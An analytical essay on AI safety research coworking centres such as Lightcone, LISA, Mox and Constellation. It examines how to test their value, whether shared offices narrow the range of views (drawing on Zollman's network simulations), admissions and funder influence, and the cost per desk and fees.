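How many people would this take? Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. If the two groups are equal in size, each needs about

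*n* = 16 / *d*²

people, where *d* is the size of the effect divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores usually vary from person to person.

| Effect of a desk on the quality score, in standard deviations | People needed in each group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 |
| 0.3 | 178 | 356 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 800 |

An effect of 0.5 is large. It would move a typical researcher from the middle of the group without desks to above more than two-thirds of that group. Yes-or-no outcomes need similar sample sizes. Detecting a rise from 30 to 50 per cent in the share of people who start a project with someone new would require a little over 90 people in each group.

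The test would be harder in practice. Suppose one in ten winners never used their desk and one in five losers found a place at another centre. Then 90 per cent of winners and 20 per cent of losers would have worked in a shared office, a difference of 70 percentage points rather than 100. The measured effect would shrink to 70 per cent of its true size, and the test would need about twice as many people.

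A single centre with 20 free desks a year couldn't run this test in a reasonable time, but several centres could run it together. If Constellation, FAR.Labs, LISA and Mox each put 20 places a year into a shared lottery, they would have 160 winners after two years. Desks are scarce, but following the losers takes little more than a survey, so the test could include twice as many losers as winners. With 160 winners and 320 losers, it could detect an effect of about 0.27 standard deviations, or about 0.4 after allowing for absentees and for losers who went elsewhere.

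A trial that assigned desks by lottery among 480 researchers would be enough to find a large benefit and perhaps a moderate one. It would probably miss a small benefit, which could still be worth having if desks were cheap. The hardest part might be finding that many suitable people who already had funding. A grantmaker could help by running the lottery among the researchers it had just funded.

The result would apply only to individuals, because anchor organisations such as Apollo bring their whole staff and a centre could not sensibly admit a random half of them. It would also depend on where the applicants who lost chose to work. The centre would look better if they worked alone at home than if they worked in a friendly university department. The organisers could give some of them a pass for an ordinary coworking office, which would help to separate the value of having colleagues in the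 same field from the value of working away from home. But this third group would need roughly as many people as each of the other two.

Centres that found all this too ambitious could instead assign desks at random every few months and ask residents who had helped them. If 5 per cent of distant pairs and 10 per cent of near neighbours exchanged useful help in a month, detecting the difference would take roughly 430 pairs of each kind. An office of 60 people contains 1,770 pairs, so it would have about enough near neighbours if a quarter of those pairs sat close together. The test would still need several rounds, because one unusually helpful person belongs to 59 of the pairs and could distort a single round.

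Assigning desks by lottery would show how close residents need to sit to help each other, though not whether they would have been better off at home. The drawback for the centre would be a few complaints about seating. Mox has some experience of hosting experiments. At a hackathon it hosted with METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, 300 people took part in a randomised trial of AI coding agents.

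## Does a shared office widen or narrow the range of views?

People in a shared office can vary in their research agendas, their opinions about risk or their backgrounds, and variety in one doesn't guarantee variety in the others. For example, 40 people might pursue 12 research agendas while nearly all of them expect AI to cause a catastrophe unless someone prevents it. They may also have similar backgrounds, for instance if most of them studied computer science at a few universities. But a lawyer, a physicist and a former civil servant could also hold all the same views.

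A shared office may well affect the range of agendas, opinions and backgrounds differently. It adds variety in agendas by giving people somewhere to pursue work that no employer supports. But it also selects people who share a concern about AI and has them eat lunch together, which could make their opinions more alike.

### Ten agendas with one fate

Fox and colleagues were mostly concerned with research agendas. They thought it was hard to know which would prove useful, so LISA would support many to "decorrelate failure", or make it less likely that all of them failed together. They also promised to guard against groupthink, and hoped the office would be a "melting pot" for researchers who thought differently. They expected some of the ideas pursued there to fail if LISA was diversifying enough.

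Suppose a centre houses ten research agendas, each with a 10 per cent chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent.

Now suppose that half the time the ten agendas share one fate, so that they all succeed or all fail, again with a 10 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least one success becomes

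0.5 × 65% + 0.5 × 10% ≈ 38%

Each agenda is as likely to succeed as before, and the average number of successes is still one. But the successes now tend to occur together, so there are more cases with none.

| How often the ten agendas share one fate | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Never | 65% |
| A quarter of the time | 51% |
| Half the time | 38% |
| Always | 10% |

Adding more agendas of the same kind helps little. If 20 agendas all succeed or fail together half the time, the chance of at least one success is 49 per cent, and adding more can't raise it above 55 per cent. A centre would do better to look for people whose ideas would fail for different reasons. If it replaced one of the original ten agendas with an independent one that had only a 5 per cent chance of success, the overall chance would rise from 38 to 39 per cent.

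This assumes that one success is enough. Some agendas may be useful only in combination, such as a method for detecting deception in a model and a method for removing it. If both have to work, two independent agendas with a 10 per cent chance each give a 1 per cent chance of success, while two whose outcomes are tied half the time and independent otherwise give 5.5 per cent. The case for diversifying is therefore strongest when the agendas are alternatives.

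The effect of a shared office also depends on how independent its researchers would be without it. Researchers who work at home may still read the same forum and apply to the same funders. Suppose ten agendas each have a 10 per cent chance of success, and that without the office there is a 25 per cent chance that they all succeed or fail together, and otherwise they are independent. If moving into one building raised that 25 per cent to 35, the chance of at least one success would fall from 51 to 46 per cent. But if having colleagues also raised each agenda's chance of success from 10 to 12 per cent, the overall chance would return to 51 per cent. A fairly small improvement in the research could thus make up for a moderate loss of independence.

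A centre's results would be weak evidence of whether sharing an office had widened or narrowed the range of views. If each of ten agendas has a 10 per cent chance of success, all ten will fail 35 per cent of the time when they are independent, and 62 per cent of the time when there is a 50 per cent chance that they all succeed or fail together. A donor who saw ten failures would therefore have only weak evidence that the centre had been too uniform. It is more useful to ask in advance what the agendas have in common.

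### What could tie agendas together

Research agendas can share an assumption even if the researchers have never met. Many current projects, for example, assume that dangerous AI systems will resemble today's language models. If a different kind of system replaces language models, tools for reading a model's internal activity and methods for monitoring its written reasoning could both stop working.

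New researchers also tend to learn from the same few people. LISA relied partly on references from MATS mentors, who were likely to recommend work they understood and valued. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Ben Pace complained that the field was too quick to treat anyone who earned some respect as a great researcher newcomers should learn from. He thought fewer than a dozen people had produced really great work and most newcomers should think fairly independently. He recalled someone who joined the offices while looking for "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano" (two alignment researchers whose disagreements had shaped the field). The person was repeating a colleague's phrase and, when Pace asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they wanted to find, admitted to knowing little about him.

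People who share a funder can fail together for reasons unrelated to their research. When FTX collapsed, the people who depended on its grants all lost their funder at once.

Daily conversation is the influence most specific to a shared office. Hoagy Cunningham did very well by taking up the problem his Moorgate colleagues were discussing. But if ten newcomers had done the same, the field would have gained ten people working on one agenda. Catalini found that neighbouring laboratories began to cite more of the same work, even in separate papers, which suggests that this kind of influence is common.

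Conversations in a shared office can broaden each resident's knowledge while reducing the number of ideas the group pursues. For example, ten residents might each arrive knowing a different approach well. After a year of lunches together, they might all know all ten approaches, but have also agreed on which is best and started working on it.

### When everyone hears the bad news

The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied a similar problem in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using simulated communities of scientists. He found that a group could become less likely to reach the truth when its members heard about more of one another's results.

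In his example, four medical researchers must choose between an old treatment they understand well and a new one that could be better or worse. The new treatment is better, but none of them knows this. Each studies the treatment she thinks is more likely to be better. At first, A and B study the old treatment, and C and D study the new one.

By bad luck, both tests give results that count against the new treatment. Each result had a 40 per cent chance of occurring if the new treatment was better and a 60 per cent chance if it was worse. A researcher who hears one such result should therefore multiply her odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. D began with 66 per cent confidence, which is odds of about 1.94 to 1. After both results, her odds are

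1.94 × 2/3 × 2/3 ≈ 0.86 to 1

or about 46 per cent confidence.

| Researcher | Confidence in the new treatment at the start | After hearing both results |
|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | 32% |
| D | 66% | 46% |

All four now think the old treatment is probably better, so they all study it. They learn nothing about the new treatment and never discover their mistake. None of them has reasoned badly, and the bad luck isn't especially rare, since two misleading results occur together 16 per cent of the time.

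If D hadn't heard about C's result, she would still have been about 56 per cent confident and would have tested the new treatment again. That test would have had a 60 per cent chance of favouring the new treatment, so the whole group would have had another chance to find evidence for it.

Zollman then simulated larger groups, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Researchers arranged in a ring, each hearing only from the two people beside her, were more likely to settle on the better option than those in a group where everyone heard from everyone, but they took much longer. Among groups of six, those with fewer connections tended to be more reliable. It also helped if a researcher's contacts weren't in touch with each other.

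A centre with open-plan desks and a common lunch resembles the arrangement in which everyone hears everything. Researchers who work at home and each correspond with two others are more like the ring. If the simulation were a good guide, a donor who cared more about getting the right answer than a quick one might let some researchers keep working at home.

### How often does this happen?

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations under a much wider range of conditions. Limiting communication helped only when learning was especially hard, with small groups, little data in each round and two options that were almost equally good.

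Zollman had given the old option a success rate of 50 per cent and the new one 50.1 per cent. This difference is so small that the new option succeeds fewer than 500 times in nearly half of all batches of 1,000 trials, so researchers often get evidence that favours the worse option. If the new option's success rate is 52.5 per cent, this happens in only about one batch in 20.

For groups of ten, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the better option succeeded 51 per cent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 per cent. Large groups also did well however they were connected. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group found the better option 99.12 per cent of the time, in an average of 20 rounds. The ring always found it, but took 1,977 rounds.

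*In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* reports no case in this model where the ring was less accurate than full communication, and none where it was much more accurate once the problem was easy. Whether the ring's small advantage was worth the wait varied. The abstract of an earlier draft called reduced communication "a robustly poor recommendation", but the published paper concludes only that people should be less confident that the effect is important in real communities.

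AI safety might be one of the hard cases. If the roughly 600 people doing technical work in 2025 were spread evenly over 40 agendas, each agenda would have only 15. Their results are also often ambiguous, because a method that works on current models may fail on more capable ones. But the simulation assumes that an abandoned option produces no further evidence. In AI safety, researchers seldom abandon an agenda completely, and someone in another city can resume one that a whole office has given up. Residents also publish much of their work online, so closing the office wouldn't stop them from learning about the same discouraging results.

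Rosenstock and colleagues suggested better remedies than keeping people uninformed. Researchers could demand more data before abandoning an idea, or a group could include people who are stubborn or like to explore unpopular options. Such people keep producing evidence about an idea after others have lost interest, and everyone can still learn from that evidence.

However, stubbornness works badly with isolation. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, Zollman (2009) found that either limited information or extreme initial beliefs could preserve a useful variety of approaches for a while. With both, the group could disagree indefinitely instead of settling on the better option. This is a good argument for a shared office, because a stubborn researcher may be much more useful among colleagues who can eventually change her mind than alone at home.

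It also complicates LISA's preference for humble and curious people. Curiosity should help, since it leads people to try unpopular ideas. A humble researcher may recognise a mistake sooner, but she may also abandon a good idea because confident people around her dislike it.

### Results and opinions

In Zollman's example, the researchers tell one another about their experiments. At lunch, people are at least as likely to give their conclusions as to describe the evidence. Someone may say that a method is a dead end without explaining that two experiments failed and a third was never finished.

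Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of this research, describes how hearing only other people's conclusions can mislead even perfectly rational people. In one example, people take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it contains more red or more blue. The first three say red. The fourth draws two blue and one red, but she knows the first person drew at least two reds, so their combined draws are at best even for blue, and the second announcement makes red a little more likely. She therefore says red, as does everyone after her, and the others never learn about her two blue marbles. If people had announced their draws instead of their conclusions, the group could have used all the evidence.

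Assaad (2025), in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, compared several ways of communicating in one simulation. Ten simulated researchers gathered evidence about a true claim for 100 rounds. In different versions, they shared their evidence, moved towards the average of their neighbours' beliefs, told one another only whether they believed the claim, or said nothing. Compared with saying nothing, sharing evidence or averaging beliefs usually made the group more accurate, though this depended on the conditions, while exchanging yes-or-no opinions generally made it less accurate.

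The simulation probably exaggerates the harm from sharing opinions, because the researchers in it treat every repetition of a colleague's view as a new experiment. Most people notice when a neighbour has said the same thing for weeks. Still, the simulation suggests that what residents tell each other may matter more than how often they talk. A seminar on someone's failed experiments is likely to do more good than a conversation about which agendas are promising.

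Sharing an opinion can also help when it summarises evidence that others haven't seen. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulated a dispute between two old theories of burning. One held that a burning substance releases phlogiston, so it should become lighter, and the other that it takes up oxygen, so it should become heavier. Eight simulated researchers observed how much gas a substance absorbed. Another eight observed changes in its mass, which pointed clearly to oxygen.

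When the researchers shared only what each theory predicted, the gas group favoured phlogiston and the mass group favoured oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory, both groups came to favour oxygen. Support in this simulation was graded and reflected accumulated evidence, so it was more informative than Assaad's yes-or-no reports. The exchange also turned out well because the better-informed group happened to be right.

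At a shared centre, someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour and someone who works on theory may understand each other's predictions and still disagree about which agenda deserves support. They would learn more by saying how confident they are and why.

People may also hide their opinions to fit in. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) models researchers who tend to do what their neighbours do, and reports that this mostly makes communities less successful. A researcher who privately prefers a neglected approach but works on the popular one produces no evidence about the neglected one. However, Zollman (2010) found that conformity made groups more reliable in some situations, and that not every way of reducing its effects helped.

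Experiments with people give the general idea some support. In several that Zollman reviewed, volunteers sometimes found better solutions to a problem when they could see less of one another's work, because they tried a wider range of options. Diversity helped most on hard problems. However, *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* cautions that ways of preserving diversity can also delay agreement on a theory that works. If powerful AI arrives soon, taking an extra five years to recognise a good method may leave the field no better off than choosing a bad one quickly.

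### Who sits at the table

The mix of people at the centres gives some protection against uniform views. Besides its resident organisations, LISA housed remote workers from Imperial College London, Edinburgh University, the Canadian AI institute Mila, the forecasting site Metaculus and the security company Lakera. Visiting programmes bring in new people every few months. In the simulations, connections between groups can spread a good idea, and a newcomer who doesn't know that the residents have dismissed an idea may try it.

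Mox goes further and says it doesn't focus on a single thesis about AI safety. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders want to halt the development of more capable AI, can drop in under its guest scheme. Research scholars from Anthropic, which develops such AI, have previewed an unpublished paper there. Speakers have included the California senator Scott Wiener, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the economist Bryan Caplan. Regular members include a podcaster and a developer of software for organising knowledge. Mox's member list is public, so outsiders can check how varied the members are.

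People at Mox seem to hold a wide range of views about what to do, but to agree that AI will bring very large changes. Someone who thinks talk of AI transforming the world is mostly hype would fail Mox's first condition for support. Most of the 12 guest partners it has named work on AI safety, and Mox describes much of its wider circle as sympathetic to effective altruism or to the rationalist community around LessWrong.

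LISA was narrower by design. Fox and colleagues saw it as an advantage that LISA was the only office in London to host only AI safety professionals. Residents can more easily find a neighbour who understands their experiments, but they are less likely to eat lunch with someone who studies discrimination by existing AI systems and thinks that talk of human extinction distracts from that problem. LISA's early speakers, such as Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, brought in different research but belonged to the same field.

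Constellation says it wants to reduce the risk of permanent loss of control to AI systems, events that kill vast numbers of people, and lasting authoritarian rule. Its staff share this concern but have varied backgrounds. The person who runs its briefings for senior decision-makers worked on civil rights for over a decade, including challenges to prison conditions. Others have worked in medicine, on nuclear weapons and at Tesla. Rachel Weinberg, who works on its events, founded The Curve, a conference where people with opposing views debate AI's future.

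Varied careers don't guarantee varied opinions, especially if people joined because they already agreed about the danger. Zollman treats diversity of opinion separately from demographic diversity because the relation between them is complicated. But people from outside a field can bring methods that its members wouldn't have considered. According to *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024), outsiders' contributions tend to use different approaches and attract unusually many citations. In a uniform field, researchers may mistake repeated success under similar conditions for certainty. If everyone at a centre tests a safety method on the same few models, their agreement is weak evidence that it works elsewhere.

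Putting people with different views in one room doesn't always help. Zollman (2012), in *Social network structure and the achievement of consensus*, found that more contact can help groups reach both agreement and the truth, but doesn't always do so. One lunchtime talk by a critic may not change anyone's views. Giving the critic a desk for three months would be a more serious attempt, because residents would have to deal with objections to their own work.

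### Choosing people like the people already there

Admissions can narrow the range of views before researchers start sharing the office. Tenants helped judge LISA's applicants for competence and cultural fit. They could assess familiar work more easily, so an unusual proposal might look weaker even to a fair judge. To address this, LISA chose advisers with different technical expertise, which should widen the range of acceptable research agendas.

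Fox and colleagues also planned to keep gathering opinions on which areas had more impact and to adjust LISA's support accordingly. This is sensible if the opinions are good, but a centre that follows the field's current judgement will tend to drop the unfashionable agendas it needs to diversify the research it supports.

Lightcone's experience shows how selection can drift. As Pace explained in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, the team mostly used three criteria:

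- It welcomed people whose work on reducing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) it respected or found exciting.
- It welcomed people and organisations in good standing among effective altruists and longtermists, who give great weight to the long-term future. Signs of good standing included widely read research, major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX, and a record of founding influential organisations.
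- It kept out people whom many others would find very unpleasant or frightening to work beside, and people who had broken important norms, for instance by lying or committing sexual assault.

Over the last year, Pace had relied heavily on the second criterion in his choices. He had come to think it admitted many people whose work and reasoning didn't impress him.

Good standing is a convenient test because the staff don't have to judge the research. But it reproduces other people's preferences, even if the centre has none of its own. Suppose 200 equally good researchers apply for desks, half of them on a popular agenda and half on an unpopular one. A funder has given grants to 40 of the first group and ten of the second. If the centre admits half of those with grants and a tenth of those without, it will take 26 people from the popular agenda and 14 from the unpopular one.

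The third criterion is harder to criticise. No centre should admit someone who endangers others, and a researcher who drives colleagues away may do harm that outweighs the value of her ideas. The rule becomes a problem when staff extend it to people who are merely awkward. Oliver Habryka felt strong social pressure to keep out people who were interesting but slightly awkward, and he gave in to it. He later thought this was probably a terrible mistake.

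His regret is relevant to the range of views because people who are bad at fitting in may also be less inclined to adopt their neighbours' views. They aren't necessarily right more often, but in Zollman's simulations a group benefits from someone who keeps testing an idea everyone else has dropped, and people who fit in easily may be less likely to do that. A centre could offer a private room or a part-time desk to someone who fits in badly, so that others can hear her results without having to spend so much time with her.

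Habryka also worried that people increasingly needed advanced machine-learning skills before they seemed entitled to contribute to alignment, and that the field was adopting the machine-learning profession's ideas of status. A philosopher or mathematician with a useful objection might then struggle to be heard, or might never apply.

### Staying away

Some alignment researchers told Habryka that they found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley's social environment and thought better away from it. He noticed that many people he had considered promising a few years earlier now felt an active urge to stay away from Berkeley.

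If dissenters leave, those who remain will agree more, even if nobody has changed their mind. A visitor might wrongly conclude that discussion had settled a question. Their departure isn't a loss for the field if the dissenters continue to work and publish, and it may even help keep their agendas independent. It is worse if they stop working on AI safety or lose touch with everyone who could correct them.

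Habryka's other examples of pressure on opinion concerned LessWrong more than the offices. Several influential people had asked him to remove or threaten action against posts on subjects such as OpenAI's commitment to alignment and the enhancement of human intelligence. None of them had argued against the posts in the comments. He thought some of the best chances of avoiding human extinction, including slowing AI progress, had trouble getting serious consideration.

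These are the impressions of one person who already felt alienated, and slowing AI progress has become a much more ordinary subject since he wrote. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both said that the frontier of AI needed to be paced. Open discussion may eventually have changed minds, or events may have forced a change that discussion had failed to produce.

A centre could test whether it narrows opinions with a short survey. It could ask new residents, in private, how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and which three agendas they consider most promising, then repeat the questions after six months. If newcomers already agree with the residents when they arrive, admissions probably explain the agreement. If their views start far apart and converge, the cause may be daily conversation or events that changed everyone's mind. Asking researchers outside the centre the same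 questions would help to tell these apart. The centre should also survey people who leave, or it would miss the sort of departure that Habryka described.

### Opinions and common funders

A funder can narrow the range of views in a shared office without asking anyone to change their mind. Suppose two researchers there have equally good ideas, but the largest grantmaker likes only the first researcher's. The first gets another year of funding, takes on an assistant and gives talks to newcomers, while the second takes a job elsewhere. After several rounds of grants, most people in the office have views the funder finds reasonable, though each may hold them sincerely.

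Researchers can also anticipate what a funder wants. An applicant who has seen three officemates win grants for one kind of project may propose something similar, and may avoid criticising the grantmaker over lunch. If her rent depends on one grant decision, the possibility that the grantmaker punishes critics may be enough to keep her quiet, even without evidence that it does.

Coefficient Giving has a particularly large role because it has funded several of the centres and much of the work done in them. Constellation's interim chief executive, Nicole Ross, also used to work at Coefficient Giving and at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Experience on both sides may make grants better informed, and it doesn't show that the funder controls anyone's opinions. But if one organisation funds both a resident's project and the building she works in, a mistake in its view of the field can affect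 both.

Lightcone made this dependence stronger by treating a grant from a major funder as a sign of good standing. After FTX failed, having received its funding was worthless as a guide to character. A centre could reduce the problem by hiding applicants' funding sources from the people who judge their research, and checking only afterwards that the applicants can support themselves.

Earning money from users gives a centre some independence. After running both the offices and Lighthaven, Habryka preferred to charge for things where possible, because he thought it made relations with users less strange and less sycophantic. Mox gets most of its income from memberships, private offices and fellowships. But a centre that depends on two large tenants may be as reluctant to offend them as to offend a donor.

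More donors would help only if they judged projects differently. Money from Anthropic's staff is now reaching AI safety and could end the field's reliance on one grantmaker, but people who have worked at the same company may share assumptions about which research is useful and which companies deserve trust. A researcher who thinks Anthropic should stop building more powerful models might find ten such donors no easier to convince than one.

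## What a place costs and who should pay

A centre's reliance on donors depends on what a place costs and how much of that the users pay. Lightcone, LISA and Mox have published enough figures for a rough calculation, though they counted different things.

### The cost of a place

Rent for the Lightcone Offices was about $70,000 a month, according to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*. Food and drink cost another $35,000 and contractors $5,000. Oliver Habryka guessed that Lightcone's staff time added about $75,000 a year, or $6,250 a month. The total was about $116,000 a month, or roughly $1,160 for each of about 100 people with standing access.

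Lightcone thought it had paid about 1.5 times as much rent as it needed to. It stayed in the WeWork while it looked for a long-term home for about a year, and often wanted to be able to leave within two months. At a normal rent of about $47,000 a month, the monthly cost per person would have been about $930, so this flexibility added about $230 per person. That was reasonable for an experiment that might have failed, but less so once the offices were full.

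Mox spends about $130,000 a month, or about $710 for each of its 183 active members. Most members don't come every day, and on a typical coworking day 50 to 80 people are there, which works out to between $1,600 and $2,600 a month for each person present. For an independent researcher who plans to come in daily, that range is a better estimate of the cost of a seat than the average per member.

Lightcone's $1,160 figure has the same problem, because people with standing access don't necessarily come every day. If 60 of the 100 people had come on a typical day, the offices would have cost about $1,940 for each person present.

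Events make Mox's figure harder to interpret, because it divides all spending among members, including the cost of hosting outsiders. If events accounted for a quarter of the spending, for instance, the rest would come to about $530 per member, or $1,220 to $1,950 per person present. Mox hasn't published the real share. Event costs make up only about 5 per cent of the 2026 budget on its fundraising page at Manifund, a funding platform, but events also use staff and rooms listed under other headings.

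Mox also says its first-year spending "annualized to roughly $1.2M", but $130,000 a month is $1.56 million a year. The lower figure is probably an average over a year when Mox was still expanding to four floors, and the higher one is probably its recent rate. Its projected 2026 costs of about $1.5 million fit this explanation. At $1.2 million a year, the cost per member would be about $550 a month.

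Mox's staff and building each account for 35 to 40 per cent of its spending, or about $46,000 to $52,000 a month. It pays less for a building with room for over 300 desks than Lightcone paid for offices that served about 100 people. But Mox spends at least seven times as much on staff as Lightcone estimated it did. Part of the difference comes from events, though Lightcone may also have underestimated how much of its team's time the offices took.

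LISA offered donors three yearly budgets when it was raising money for a larger office with 120 places. The basic budget covered staff wages and minimal office functions for $1.22 million, or about $850 a place each month. The second added subsidised space for individuals and new organisations, which brought the total to $2.28 million, or about $1,580 a place each month. LISA didn't explain in the proposal how much rent it expected tenants to pay under the basic budget, so $850 may be only the donors' share of the cost of a place. The third budget, $3.74 million, added the ten research fellowships, though they account for only about $1 million of the extra $1.46 million.

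| Centre and budget | Monthly cost | Shared among | Cost per person per month | Cost per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Offices | $116,000 | About 100 people with standing access | $1,160 | $13,950 |
| Lightcone Offices at a normal rent | $93,000 | The same | $930 | $11,150 |
| LISA, basic budget | $102,000 | 120 places | $850 | $10,200 |
| LISA, with subsidised space | $190,000 | 120 places | $1,580 | $19,000 |
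| Mox, early 2026 | $130,000 | 183 active members | $710 | $8,500 |
| Mox, early 2026 | $130,000 | 50 to 80 people present | $1,600–$2,600 | $19,500–$31,200 |

Mox believes its costs compare favourably with those of Constellation, Lighthaven and LISA. Its cost per desk is low, at about $430 a month ($130,000 spread over 300 desks). But most of those desks are empty on a typical day, so filling the building would improve Mox's finances more than small savings on items such as snacks. Mox hopes to have 120 to 150 daily users, which would reduce the monthly cost per person present to between about $1,070 and $1,330, even if its expenses rise to $160,000 a month.

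### A desk compared with a grant

Providing a desk costs much less than supporting a researcher. A year at a Lightcone desk cost about $14,000, while LISA budgeted about $100,000 a year for each research fellow. The 2026 *Astra Fellowship* at Constellation offered $8,400 a month for living costs, about the same yearly rate, plus about $15,000 a month for computing.

A donor with $1 million could support ten researchers at $100,000 each, or almost nine if each also had a $14,000 desk. The smaller group would have to get 14 per cent more done per person to match the larger one. In general, a desk pays for itself when

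*gain in a researcher's output > cost of the desk ÷ cost of the researcher*

| Researcher's yearly cost without a desk | Gain needed to justify a $14,000 desk |
|---|---|
| $60,000 (the rate of a MATS stipend) | 23% |
| $100,000 (a planned LISA fellowship) | 14% |
| $281,000 (an Astra fellow, with computing, at a full-year rate) | 5% |

A desk is therefore easiest to justify for the most expensive researchers. This is a little awkward for centres that exist partly for people with small grants, because those people would have to benefit more from a desk for a donor to prefer funding it over another grant.

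The comparison understates the case for the centres if the researcher needs a desk anyway. If a coworking desk costs $6,000 a year, the choice is between spending $106,000 and $114,000, and the gain needed falls to about 7.5 per cent. A gain of that size seems quite plausible for someone like Hoagy Cunningham, who could lose weeks in a library. But nobody has measured the gain, and it could easily be zero for someone who already works well at home with good collaborators.

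The office can also be a small part of what a centre provides. Five months of Astra's stipend and computing budget come to $117,000, whereas a place at Lightcone's rate would cost $5,800 for the same period. Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* covers housing in Berkeley, travel, workspace and weekday meals. Charging people on these programmes for a desk would make little sense, since Constellation would be taking back money that it or its partners had just provided.

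### Should residents pay?

Free desks help people who have little money. Mox's private offices start at $3,200 a month for four people, plus $800 for each additional person. An $800 desk would take 16 per cent of a MATS stipend, and a larger share of the income of someone living on savings. If a centre turned away someone who couldn't pay, it might lose a better researcher than the one it admitted instead.

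A subsidy also makes economic sense even when everyone can afford the fee, because residents help their neighbours without being paid for it. A resident might value a $1,160 place at only $800, while her neighbours get $500 worth of help from her. Her presence is worth $1,300 in total, more than the place costs, but she won't come if she has to pay the full price.

This argument is stronger when an office has empty desks. Lightcone spent about $350 a month on food for each person with access, including some food for guests. Giving an empty desk to one more resident would have cost little beyond her meals. Mox has more than 200 empty desks on a typical day, so it loses almost nothing by admitting someone who pays $200. Once an office is full, however, giving one person a cheap place means turning someone else away.

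Fees are most useful for showing whether residents value the office. A free office can be full of people who would barely notice if it closed, and its managers would find it hard to tell. If residents have to pay $900 a month and keep coming, they, or whoever funds them, presumably think the place is worth about that much. This is better evidence than a testimonial, though what people will pay also depends on their wealth. A rich company might keep a desk it seldom uses, while a researcher who badly needs one might be unable to afford it.

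When the Lightcone Offices were closing, Ben Pace offered to put users in touch with WeWork to rent their own rooms for $1,000 to $6,000 a month, depending on the number of desks. The number who accepted would have been only a partial test of what the offices were worth to them, because the rented rooms would have come without Lightcone's meals and, quite possibly, without their old neighbours.

Habryka prefers fees mainly because relations with users seemed less sycophantic at Lighthaven, which mostly charges, than at the offices. Someone with a free desk depends on the host's goodwill and may hesitate to complain about the host's judgement, or even the food. A paying customer can complain and leave if necessary, and the host has a reason to listen. Habryka favours charging even though he expects it to prevent many arrangements that would have benefited both sides.

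His comparison doesn't isolate the effect of charging, because Lighthaven also has far fewer permanent residents and mostly hosts short programmes, and people may flatter a host less when they stay only briefly. Lighthaven's pricing also leaves some incentive to flatter, since organisers who want a discount have a reason to agree with Lightcone about what makes the world better. Lightcone's *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* gives a rough guide of $100 to $250 per person per day for retreats and conferences, but Lightcone sets prices case by case and offers large discounts, or free use, to groups whose work it thinks makes the world better.

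Fox, Brozowski and colleagues wrote in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)* that LISA charged long-term residents to cover its costs, at rates that depended on their circumstances. It hosted a limited number of short-term visitors for free and asked people who couldn't pay to get in touch anyway. This admits more people than a single price would, but someone has to decide who is poor enough for a lower rate, and a shy applicant with some savings may not ask for one. Residents may also discover that one pays twice as much as another.

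A published price would remove most of the bargaining, and a separate fund could pay it for people who can't. Mox has considered a similar fund. Its plans for $1.2 million in donations included $150,000 to sponsor organisations and individuals who needed a subsidy, enough for about 15 people for a year at $800 a month. Mox intended to choose them by how excellent and well aligned their work was, so they would still need to impress the centre they rented from. It would be better if somebody outside the centre chose, or if the fund went by income among people the centre had already admitted.

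Mox's guest programme avoids the problem by limiting free visits. Mox announced that members of partner organisations would get two a month. Nobody needs to bargain over that, and anyone who wants to come every day has to become a paying member.

### Mox's plan to break even

In early 2026 Mox earned about $100,000 a month from memberships, offices and fellowships. This covered about 77 per cent of its costs, and donors had to cover the remaining $30,000 a month. Mox believed it could support itself by the end of the year. It expected monthly revenue to grow by $10,000 to $15,000 each month for another three to six months, while expenses levelled off at about $160,000 a month.

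Under this forecast, three months of growth at the slower rate would bring revenue to only $130,000, leaving Mox $30,000 short. Six months at the slower rate would just cover expenses, and six months at the faster rate would produce a monthly surplus of $30,000. On Manifund, Mox gave a slightly lower estimate of steady expenses, $150,000 a month, and projected revenue of $1.4 million for 2026. That revenue would average $117,000 a month, nearer the slow end of the forecast, and fall about $100,000 short of the year's projected costs.

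It is still unclear whether Mox will break even. The year has not ended, and by autumn 2026 its fundraising page had no later revenue figures. Mox also planned to ask for donations every year to pay for building improvements, so breaking even would mean covering only its running costs. The improvements it had in mind, including more phone booths and a better interior, would cost about $400,000.

Mox expected about 35 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from memberships, 35 per cent from private offices, 20 per cent from programmes and 10 per cent from events. Memberships would bring in $490,000, or about $220 a month for each of the 183 members, and less per member if membership grows as planned. A typical member therefore pays much less than the $710 average cost. Office tenants, visiting fellowships and donors make up the difference.

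Earning the money takes work too. Joel Becker, a supporter who had hosted events at Mox, wrote on its fundraising page that Mox was missing some obvious opportunities, such as happy hours with staff from the major AI companies. Austin Chen agreed, and partly blamed the time his team spent chasing random ways to pay the bills, such as leasing offices to tech start-ups. Fees may make a centre more independent of its donors, but they can also lead it to serve whichever customers have money. A start-up that pays $3,200 a month for an office helps Mox's budget but may be less useful to the researchers working there.

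### Who has paid so far

The grants below all came from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, or from foundations acting on its recommendation.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| LISA | £640,000 over two years (about $821,000) | Coworking space |
| LISA | $237,000 | General support |
| LISA | £563,600 in July 2024 (about $739,000) | General support |
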